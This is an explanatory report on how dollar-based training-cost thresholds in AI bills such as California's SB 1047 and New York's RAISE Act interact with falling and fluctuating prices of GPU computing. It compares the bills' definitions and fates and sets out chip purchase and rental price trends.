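# Dollar training-cost thresholds in AI laws and the falling price of computing

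## What does it mean to regulate an AI model by what it cost to train?

A training-cost threshold applies a law to an AI model if the computing used to train it cost more than a set sum, usually $100 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained such a threshold, as did an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Computing tends to get cheaper, so $100 million pays for a bigger training run over time, and the law's reach changes without any amendment. Whether the law becomes looser or tighter depends on what the sum is compared with, and people can easily disagree without noticing that they are using different comparisons.

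### What training consists of

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training sets those numbers. A computer feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and acquires general ability. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, using less computing.

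Training a model consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer the word "operations" because future training might use whole-number arithmetic instead of floating-point. They also distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and take about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,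 a law-firm summary of that report.

Developers can work out the total from their hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in a real training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. The other method ignores the hardware and multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of pieces of training data, then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a fuller calculation gives 4.06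 × 10^25. Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the hardware formula converts 4 × 10^25 operations into roughly ten weeks of running time, or about 28 million chip-hours.

Researchers disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually added around 1% when they wrote, and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring every version would be a burden. That argument is weaker now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, and they would count all computing that directly changes the released model's weights. Both approaches measure only the final training run and leave out experiments and abandoned attempts, so they capture much less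 than a developer's total spending on computing and none of its spending on staff.

### Why lawmakers want a number before there is a model

Legislators worried about dangerous AI models would ideally regulate only those models, but nobody can measure danger directly, and the closest substitutes become available late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, treats a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and apply heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. The quantity might describe the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of the model, the model's performance on tests, or its effect on the world (such as the number of users).

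These quantities become known at different moments, which the California study calls their determination time. A developer can estimate training compute while drawing up the budget, but it can't get test results until there is a model to test, or user numbers until people are using it. The timing limits what a law can require. A duty to guard the model against theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that it applied. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the run will exceed a given number of operations.

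Computing has other advantages for regulators. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer can make a model do badly on a test on purpose, but training it with less computing and the same methods generally makes it weaker. Heavy computing is also expensive, so a high threshold spares university groups and small firms. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), thresholds based on computing, revenue or spending are more common in regulation than definitions based on what a model can do.

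The weakness is that training compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose. The link between training compute and ability has recently loosened further, since the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing part of capability gains to post-training and to extra computing while the model is in use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends using training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. Some mistakes are acceptable in a first filter if a better assessment follows. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree and advise against using training compute alone.

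### Two kinds of line

An operations line is a legal threshold stated as a number of operations. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, had one at 10^26. A dollar line is a threshold stated as an amount spent, or deemed to have been spent, on training compute.

Money thresholds are familiar in law. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and that banks with more than $250 billion in assets face heightened supervision. Both thresholds measure the size of the business, which is close to what legislators care about. A dollar threshold for AI is less direct, because it uses training cost as a proxy for the amount of computation, and computation as a proxy for the model's ability. The amount of computation a dollar buys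 also keeps changing.

A dollar threshold has the advantage of adjusting automatically to the market price of computing. A developer that cannot spend $100 million on a training run stays under a $100 million threshold however cheap computing becomes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing thresholds based on the number of operations stay fixed while training runs grow. Cheaper computing then brings more and more developers over them, including start-ups and academics whom legislators may never have meant to cover. Regulators can revise these thresholds, but they have to act to do so. Heim and Koessler describe an alternative in which a built-in rule moves the threshold, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Bommasani and colleagues find training compute a more attractive measure than monetary cost, which they regard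 as hard to calibrate across different developers.

### From rent to operations

Some developers train on their own chips and others rent them. Rental prices are quoted in dollars per GPU-hour, meaning one hour's use of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes quotes scattered among the largest cloud companies, smaller specialised ones, online marketplaces and private contracts. CF Benchmarks, which also publishes a rental index, observes that no reference price is widely established. The GPU-hour is nonetheless on its way to becoming a traded commodity. CME Group (2026), which runs derivatives exchanges, announced plans in August for futures contracts on the rent of two Nvidia chips. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes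 Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) reported in October that US regulators had extended their review of the contracts to 9 November.

Rental prices matter even for a developer that owns its chips. To apply a dollar threshold to such a developer, someone has to work out what the computing would have cost on the market. This deemed cost may differ from what the developer actually paid.

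With a price in hand, one can translate any dollar line into operations:

operations equivalent = dollar sum ÷ price per operation

Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1. Then $100 million, or 10^8 dollars, buys 10^8 × 10^18 = 10^26 operations. If the price halves to 50 cents, the same $100 million threshold in the law corresponds to twice as many operations, 2 × 10^26.

The price per operation is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of operations it completes in an hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the round figure of $1 per 10^18 operations corresponds to a rent of around $1.44 an hour. The price falls if the rent drops, if a faster chip is available at the same rent, or if the same chip is better utilised. It can also rise when demand for chips outruns supply, and a fixed dollar threshold then corresponds to fewer operations.

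Modest differences in these inputs can decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same rent, but with 40% utilisation of a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the run costs $125 million. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on two much smaller models, provides a real example. Its larger model took about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That comes to 4.6 × 10^23 operations using utilisation figures measured in training the smaller model, but less than half as many if utilisation is assumed to be a flat 30%. The hours, and therefore the rent, are the same on either assumption. In this respect, a dollar threshold based on rented hours is easier to apply than an operations threshold, but unlike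 an operations threshold it needs an agreed price.

### Three meanings of drift

People who say that a threshold "drifts" may be comparing it with a fixed number of operations, with the largest training runs of the day, or with a fixed level of capability. An example with invented figures shows how the first two comparisons can lead to different conclusions.

| | At the start | Some years later |
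|---|---|---|
| Price of 10^18 operations | $1 | $0.50 |
| Operations equivalent of a $100 million line | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $200 million | $800 million |
| Operations in the largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Line as a share of the largest run | one half | one eighth |

A developer can now do twice as many training operations before the law applies. But the largest training run has grown faster over the same years, so the threshold has fallen from half the size of that run to an eighth.

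The price of computing has no part in the second result. The line's operations equivalent is $100 million divided by the price, and the operations in the largest run are the spending on that run divided by the price. When one divides the first by the second the price cancels, and what remains is $100 million over the spending on the largest run. A dollar line therefore falls behind the frontier, in the sense of the largest runs, exactly as fast as spending on those runs grows. If spending stood still the line would keep its place, however cheap computing became. (This supposes that the leading developer's computing has the same price per operation as the law assumes, which need not hold exactly.)

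A threshold that has been "left behind" still covers the biggest models, which exceed it by more than before. At the start of the example, the law covers training runs costing between $100 million and $200 million. Later it covers runs costing between $100 million and $800 million, including models well short of the frontier.

Capability is the hardest of the three to determine, because methods improve as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and Erben and colleagues note that even a fixed operations threshold will therefore capture increasingly capable models over time. Models just under the threshold will become more capable too. Under a dollar threshold, they gain both from better methods and from the additional operations that the same money buys. Suppose that, over the years covered by the table, better methods halved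 the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. A model just under the dollar threshold would then be trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and perform like one that would have needed 4 × 10^26 at the start. Researchers call this adjusted quantity effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against relying on it for now, since its value depends on the measure of performance used and there is no agreed measure.

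They also point out that better methods change what a given number of operations can produce, while cheaper hardware changes only who can afford those operations. Raising a threshold because computing has become cheaper keeps the law from applying to smaller developers, but Heim and Koessler object that society accepts a higher level of risk in exchange. With a dollar threshold, that exchange happens automatically whenever the price of computing falls.

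## Which laws and bills have used a dollar test, and what became of them?

Since 2024, legislators in five US states have drafted bills that set dollar thresholds for AI models. California's came first, a Massachusetts senator copied it almost word for word, and New York, Michigan and Illinois produced variants. All five bills use a figure of $100 million. They differ on which computing counts towards it, whether the number of operations also matters, and which date's prices the developer uses. Only New York's became law, and the governor signed it on condition that the legislature amend it the following year.

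### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar figure in its definition of a "covered model" when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The definition therefore tied the law to the level of ability that 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. As better methods reached that level with less computing, the law would have applied to smaller and smaller training runs.

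Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law-firm note from the following day, explained the 10^26 figure as meaning a system that would cost over $100 million to train. Four months later, the dollar figure became a legal condition.

The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, but much of the technology industry opposed it. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on a town hall event, lists among the opponents the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance (backed by Meta and IBM) and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener announced at the event that the definition would soon require a training cost of at least $100 million on top of the 10^26 operations. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told the audience. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, said the bill targeted a very small number of companies that spend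 hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A dollar threshold suits this kind of assurance because a founder knows whether the company can spend $100 million on one training run, but may have little idea how far it is from 10^26 operations.

The June amendment added the $100 million threshold and deleted the clause on similar performance, so the bill no longer covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they were. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the bill, objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it would now loosen over time instead of tightening. He cited rough estimates of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on older A100 chips, and expected the price to drop below $100 million within the year. After that, the dollar threshold would decide which models the bill covered. He thought the practical damage might be small, since the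 leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run. He also thought nobody could now seriously claim that the bill threatened academics or small businesses.

Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm writing for business clients, described the same drift in July. It said that $100 million and 10^26 operations were then roughly the same threshold, but that the bill fixed the dollar amount and clients should expect that amount to buy more computing over time. No existing model was in scope. The firm put the largest training run to date, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations and expected someone to pass 10^26 within a year. People following the bill closely could therefore have known about the drift before the final votes in August.

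The bill's supporters presented the fixed sum as a strength. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in an analysis for its hearing on 18 June, responded to "misconception" about the bill and stressed that only future legislation could alter the $100 million. The committee also proposed letting a state body change the number of operations from 2027. The final bill would have given this power to California's Government Operations Agency, with the original number staying in place until the agency adopted a new one. Because a model had to meet both the cost and the operations thresholds, the agency could have narrowed the law by raising the number of operations, but lowering it would not have brought in models costing less than $100 million.

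The legislature also used a sum of money to protect people who fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Many people fine-tune models they have downloaded. Under the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, and the state body could change that number too. In August Wiener added a second condition, a cost above $10 million. Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the condition was meant to protect people who work with open models and that no government agency would be able to change it. At the round price of $1 per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the new condition would at first have exempted nobody. It would have begun to matter if the price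 fell to a third of that, or if the agency cut its number below 10^25.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. Its final text covered a model if the developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, which the developer had to calculate reasonably using "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". At a market price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be deemed to cost $150 million, and the law would apply. At 60 cents, the same run would be deemed to cost $90 million and would not be covered. From 2026 the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with Californian consumer prices.

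The first June wording required the developer to assess prices "at the time of training", which could mean any point in a run lasting months. Later wording referred to the start of training. This fits the rest of the bill better, since several duties applied before training began and the developer had to know by then whether they applied to it. Cloud companies would also have needed the definition, because operators of large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model intended to do so.

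The August change seems to have left a gap. The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, including fine-tuned copies, but the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text treated a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting slip, since Calvin presents the $10 million threshold as relief for the person doing the fine-tuning and mentions none for the original developer.

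No court had to settle this, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the central question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks, regardless of either. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. These objections apply to any threshold based on size, including one of 10^26 operations with no dollar test. Newsom did not mention the falling price of computing, although he wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology.

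### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on 27 March 2025, six months after the veto. It kept California's two conditions, more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, but used its own definition of "compute cost". The first print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined it as the cost of the computing used to train a model, at average United States market prices for cloud compute at the start of training. The second, New York State Senate print 6953-A, required average *published* market prices. The third, New York State Senate print 6953-B, also limited the cost to computing used in the "final training run".

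Both additions change the result. An outsider can look up published prices, whereas much computing is sold under private contracts. Because only the final training run counted, a developer could spend well over $100 million on computing for a project, including experiments, and stay under the threshold. The act did not define "final training run", and it is unclear whether the term included fine-tuning after the main run.

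New York's RAISE Act also tried to deal with distillation, which California's bill did not mention. In distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar capabilities. This can cost far less than building those capabilities from scratch. A cost threshold misses the smaller model because most of its capabilities come from a training run that someone else paid for. The Act therefore treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The first two prints applied this rule regardless of what the distillation cost. The third applied it only if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

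The duties fell only on a "large developer", which the act defined with its third dollar test. Under the third print, a large developer was anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in aggregate compute costs on training frontier models. A company that trained one full-sized frontier model met the aggregate test, since that model alone cost more than $100 million. The test made a difference to companies that only distilled. If a company's only frontier model is one it distilled from a rival's for $8 million, it has spent far less than $100 million and has no duties. If a company that has already trained a $150 million model spends the same $8 million on distillation, the full duties apply to the small model as well. The aggregate had no time limit, so a company that had once passed $100 million stayed above it.

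The earlier prints instead required a large developer to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. Any full-sized frontier model cost at least twenty times that much. Accounts of the signed law sometimes repeat this earlier version. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law-firm note, attributes to the signed law the $5 million developer test, a yearly independent audit and a section protecting employees who report dangers. All three are in the second print and none is in the third. The legislature's later amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, confirms that the third print became law, since it identifies the law it repeals as the text of bills S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B.

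In the first print, compute cost also determined the fines. The attorney general could seek up to 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones, and developers had to report that total every year. The second print replaced the percentages with caps of $10 million and $30 million. These equal 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum fines for developers with totals above that amount. The second print also dropped the reporting duty, which would have told the state regularly which developers were near the threshold.

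The first two prints also required anyone whose planned training run would make them a large developer to write a safety protocol before training. The third print dropped this requirement, so the main duties arose only before a model's release. It still calculated cost using prices at the start of training, although no duty required developers to know the cost that early.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. According to Cooley, she attached a memo that recorded her concerns and made her signature conditional on lawmakers agreeing to amend the act in 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses only a test of 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The original act was due to take effect ninety days after its signing, which also fell in March, so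 it may have taken effect before the repeal. But Cooley gives 1 January 2027 as the amended act's effective date and describes the time until then as time to prepare, so it seems that no developer ever had to apply New York's dollar tests.

### Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts

Michigan's bill is the only one of the five with no threshold based on the number of computing operations. Representative Lightner introduced the Michigan Legislature's *Artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), House Bill 4668, on 24 June 2025. The bill defines a "large developer" as one that has developed a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with computing worth at least $5 million, and has developed foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total within the preceding 12 months. It values the computing at the "prevailing market prices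 of cloud computing in the United States" when the developer used it.

The yearly total makes this a different kind of test from California's. A company that trains twenty-five models in a year at $4.5 million each, plus one at $6 million, spends $118.5 million and qualifies, although none of its models is near the frontier. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act would have applied to it. A company that completes a $300 million model and then develops nothing for a year no longer meets the definition, even if millions of people are still using the model. Pricing the computing when it is used tracks the market more closely over a long training run than pricing it all on the first day, but a developer near the threshold cannot be certain whether it qualifies until the run is over.

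The Michigan bill has no inflation clause and, unlike California's and New York's, does not make the developer responsible for assessing the price. The House referred it to its Judiciary Committee when it was introduced. Its duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, but Michigan had not enacted it by July 2026. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counted Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI safety law, after California and New York.

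Illinois enacted SB 315, whose thresholds closely follow those of California's later law, SB 53, and of New York's amended act. A rival bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one with a compute cost above $100 million. Either condition was enough, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would remain covered even if computing became cheaper. The bill did not define "compute cost", so it is unclear whether it meant market prices or what the developer paid, whether experiments counted, or which day's prices applied.

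Because SB 3444 was a liability shield, this vagueness would have given a developer near the line a reason to make its training run look expensive, whereas the other bills favor making it look cheap. The developer of a frontier model would not have been liable for critical harms (100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage) if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A model below both thresholds got no protection. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official history, shows three extensions of its committee deadline, and on 22 May the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

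Senator Barry Finegold filed a close copy of SB 1047 in Massachusetts on 17 January 2025, less than four months after Newsom's veto. *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), first docketed as SD 1909 and then numbered S.37, repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, its fine-tuning thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and its rule on average market prices at the start of training. The Massachusetts text counts a copy as a derivative if it has undergone modifications "related to fine-tuning", where California's text has "unrelated", and this change removes the apparent gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies. The bill also uses Boston-area consumer prices instead of Californian ones in its inflation clause, and its definition omits the power to change the number of operations from 2027.

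On 16 October 2025 a joint committee replaced the copy with a new draft, S.2630, which went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's bill history. A summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 describes the draft's large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. In July 2026 the Senate attached AI regulations to a different bill, an economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision, sponsored by Finegold, under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the package since 30 July and must agree by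 5 January 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse.

| Bill | Sum | Operations test | Price basis | Date of pricing | Inflation clause | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (final text) | Over $100m; over $10m for fine-tuning | AND 10^26; AND 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Average market prices of cloud compute | Start of training or fine-tuning | Yes, California consumer prices | Vetoed September 2024 |
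| New York RAISE Act (as signed) | Over $100m per model and in total per developer; over $5m for distilled models | AND 10^26; none for distilled models | Average published US cloud prices, final training run only | Start of training | None | Signed December 2025; replacement signed March 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5m for one model and $100m in total over 12 months | None | Prevailing US cloud prices | When the computing is used | None | Sent to House Judiciary Committee, June 2025; not law by July 2026 |
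| Illinois SB 3444 | Over $100m | OR 10^26 | Not stated | Not stated | None | Returned to Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| Massachusetts SD 1909 / S.37 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yes, Boston-area consumer prices | Redrafted as S.2630, October 2025 |

### Training cost in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions training cost but sets no dollar or euro threshold for models. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that number. Annex XIII lists the criteria for such a decision, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, number of users and the amount of computation used in training. The Commission may measure that computation in operations or infer it from a combination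 of other variables, such as the estimated cost of training, the time it took and the energy it consumed.

The annex treats cost as evidence of the number of operations when nobody outside the company knows that number. It sets no sum of money, so no threshold moves when computing becomes cheaper. But an official who converts a cost estimate into operations needs prices from the period when the developer trained the model, because today's lower prices would make the training run look larger than it was.

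## How much more computing does a dollar buy each year?

The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 45% a year between 2023 and 2025, but rental prices were less predictable. The rent of an H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, fell by more than 40% between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by almost 40% in five months. The California, New York, Michigan and Massachusetts bills all value training at the market price of cloud computing, which is a rental price. Better chips therefore increase the amount of computing needed to reach these thresholds only if they also bring rents down.

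### Purchase prices

The most thorough evidence on purchase prices comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips each company sells. Its 2026 study covers 24 chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, including those of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter it calculates:

performance per dollar = combined peak performance of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

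Chips that sell more count for more in the trend. Across the twelve quarters, the trend line for performance per dollar rises by 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars, which means doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. Over five years, performance per dollar would grow less than fivefold at the bottom of that range and more than twelvefold at the top. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45% a year, which is the fairer figure to compare with a fixed sum in a statute.

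Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit number but takes up twice the memory, and many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that can perform either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second either way. On this measure, the average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

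The bills count every operation equally, regardless of how many bits each number uses. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore perform up to twice as many operations with $100 million of rented computing, although Epoch AI's measure would not change.

Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year because buyers moved to a new generation of chips. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked went to the H100 and the related H200. By the last quarter of 2025, almost 80% went to the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The GB200 offered 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB300 offered 2.3 times.

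The price of any one chip changed much less. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so buyers of that chip got only about 15% more performance per dollar after two years. Because progress depends heavily on new chip generations, the annual rate varies with the dates compared. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, while fitting a trend to all twelve quarters gives 49%.

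Epoch AI's figures have several limits as a guide to training costs:

- They use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. A chip can gain on this measure without speeding up a real training run by the same amount, for instance if its memory or its connections to other chips are the bottleneck.
- They cover the price of the chip and not the rest of the server. A rental customer also pays, through the rent, for the server, the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit.
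- They value Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, although an outside customer would likely have paid much more for it. Nvidia's share of spending is large enough to limit the effect on the average.
- They stop at the end of 2025, just before a sharp rise in server prices.

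Earlier figures were somewhat lower. Among 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew by about a third each year. For the 26 chips that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was close to two years. Those figures weight every chip model equally, regardless of sales, and they count 32-bit operations, so they miss much of the gain from hardware built for numbers with fewer bits. It is therefore unclear whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's own longer comparison suggests that it may not have, since the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year.

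### Rental prices

Customers who commit to renting a chip for months or years get a lower rate than on-demand customers, who rent by the hour and can leave when they like. Contract customers often pay part of the bill in advance. Most of the market works on contracts of at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which introduced a public price index for one-year H100 contracts. Every month, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers about prices and publishes the range that contains the middle half of the prices.

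In the first half of 2023, one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis recorded $2.20 to $2.50 in the second quarter of 2024 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. At the midpoint of each range, the rent fell from $3.05 to $1.70, so a dollar came to buy about 80% more H100 time. That is a gain of roughly 25% a year, well below the 45% for chip buyers. The comparison slightly favors buying, because Epoch AI's average includes people moving to better chips. The H100's rent fell much faster than its purchase price.

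The trend then reversed, and the midpoint rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s (the B200 is another Blackwell chip) for any length of time. Half of the companies it asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index of H100 rents, which combines the contract survey with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The index fell slightly, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while one-year contracts became 38% more expensive. A likely reason is that companies offering on-demand chips rarely change their prices. When demand rises, they first fill their empty machines and only later raise the price. A bill that relies on published prices could therefore fail to reflect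 a shortage for several months.

Published prices did rise later in the year. The H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Within 30 days, the price had swung between about $2.50 and more than $3. Nebius, an AI cloud company, announced on 17 September that it would raise its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news brief, lists larger increases for newer chips, including 21% for the B300.

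In early November, the median price of an H100 was $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for customers who reserved in advance, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). Both are list prices and exclude privately negotiated contracts, so comparing them with the $2.35 of March does not show how much rents rose. The increases that SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Nebius each recorded within their own prices are better evidence of a rise.

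By Sarı's figures, the median on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of the increase probably reflects expensive chips joining the list, because the group includes the B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips, and that generation had barely begun to sell in October 2024.

By late November the market may have turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within weeks.

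### Why rents can rise while chips improve

A cloud company has already paid for its chips, so what it can charge depends on what customers are willing to pay and what else they could rent. If a new chip does twice the work of an old one at the same hourly rent, customers will leave the old chip unless its rent falls by half. Better chips normally make computing cheaper for renters in this way, and before late 2025 most of the industry expected Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down similarly.

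The argument depends on customers being able to get the new chip. If every Blackwell machine is taken, a company that needs computing this month has to rent an H100 or go without, so the H100's owner can charge more. According to SemiAnalysis, the wait for new Blackwell installations in March 2026 stretched to June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were willing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud, and a few sublet parts of the clusters they had rented.

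SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage mainly to demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter, and image generators, video generators and AI agents all needed large amounts of computing. AI developers also renewed the contracts on their H100s, in some cases until 2028 and at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, so those chips did not return to the market.

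Supply also tightened at the same time. Some memory chips cost four or five times as much in early 2026 as a year before. Server manufacturers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres because they no longer expected good enough returns. These delays and cancellations matter for dollar thresholds because they mean that the cost of building new capacity can raise the rent on chips bought years ago.

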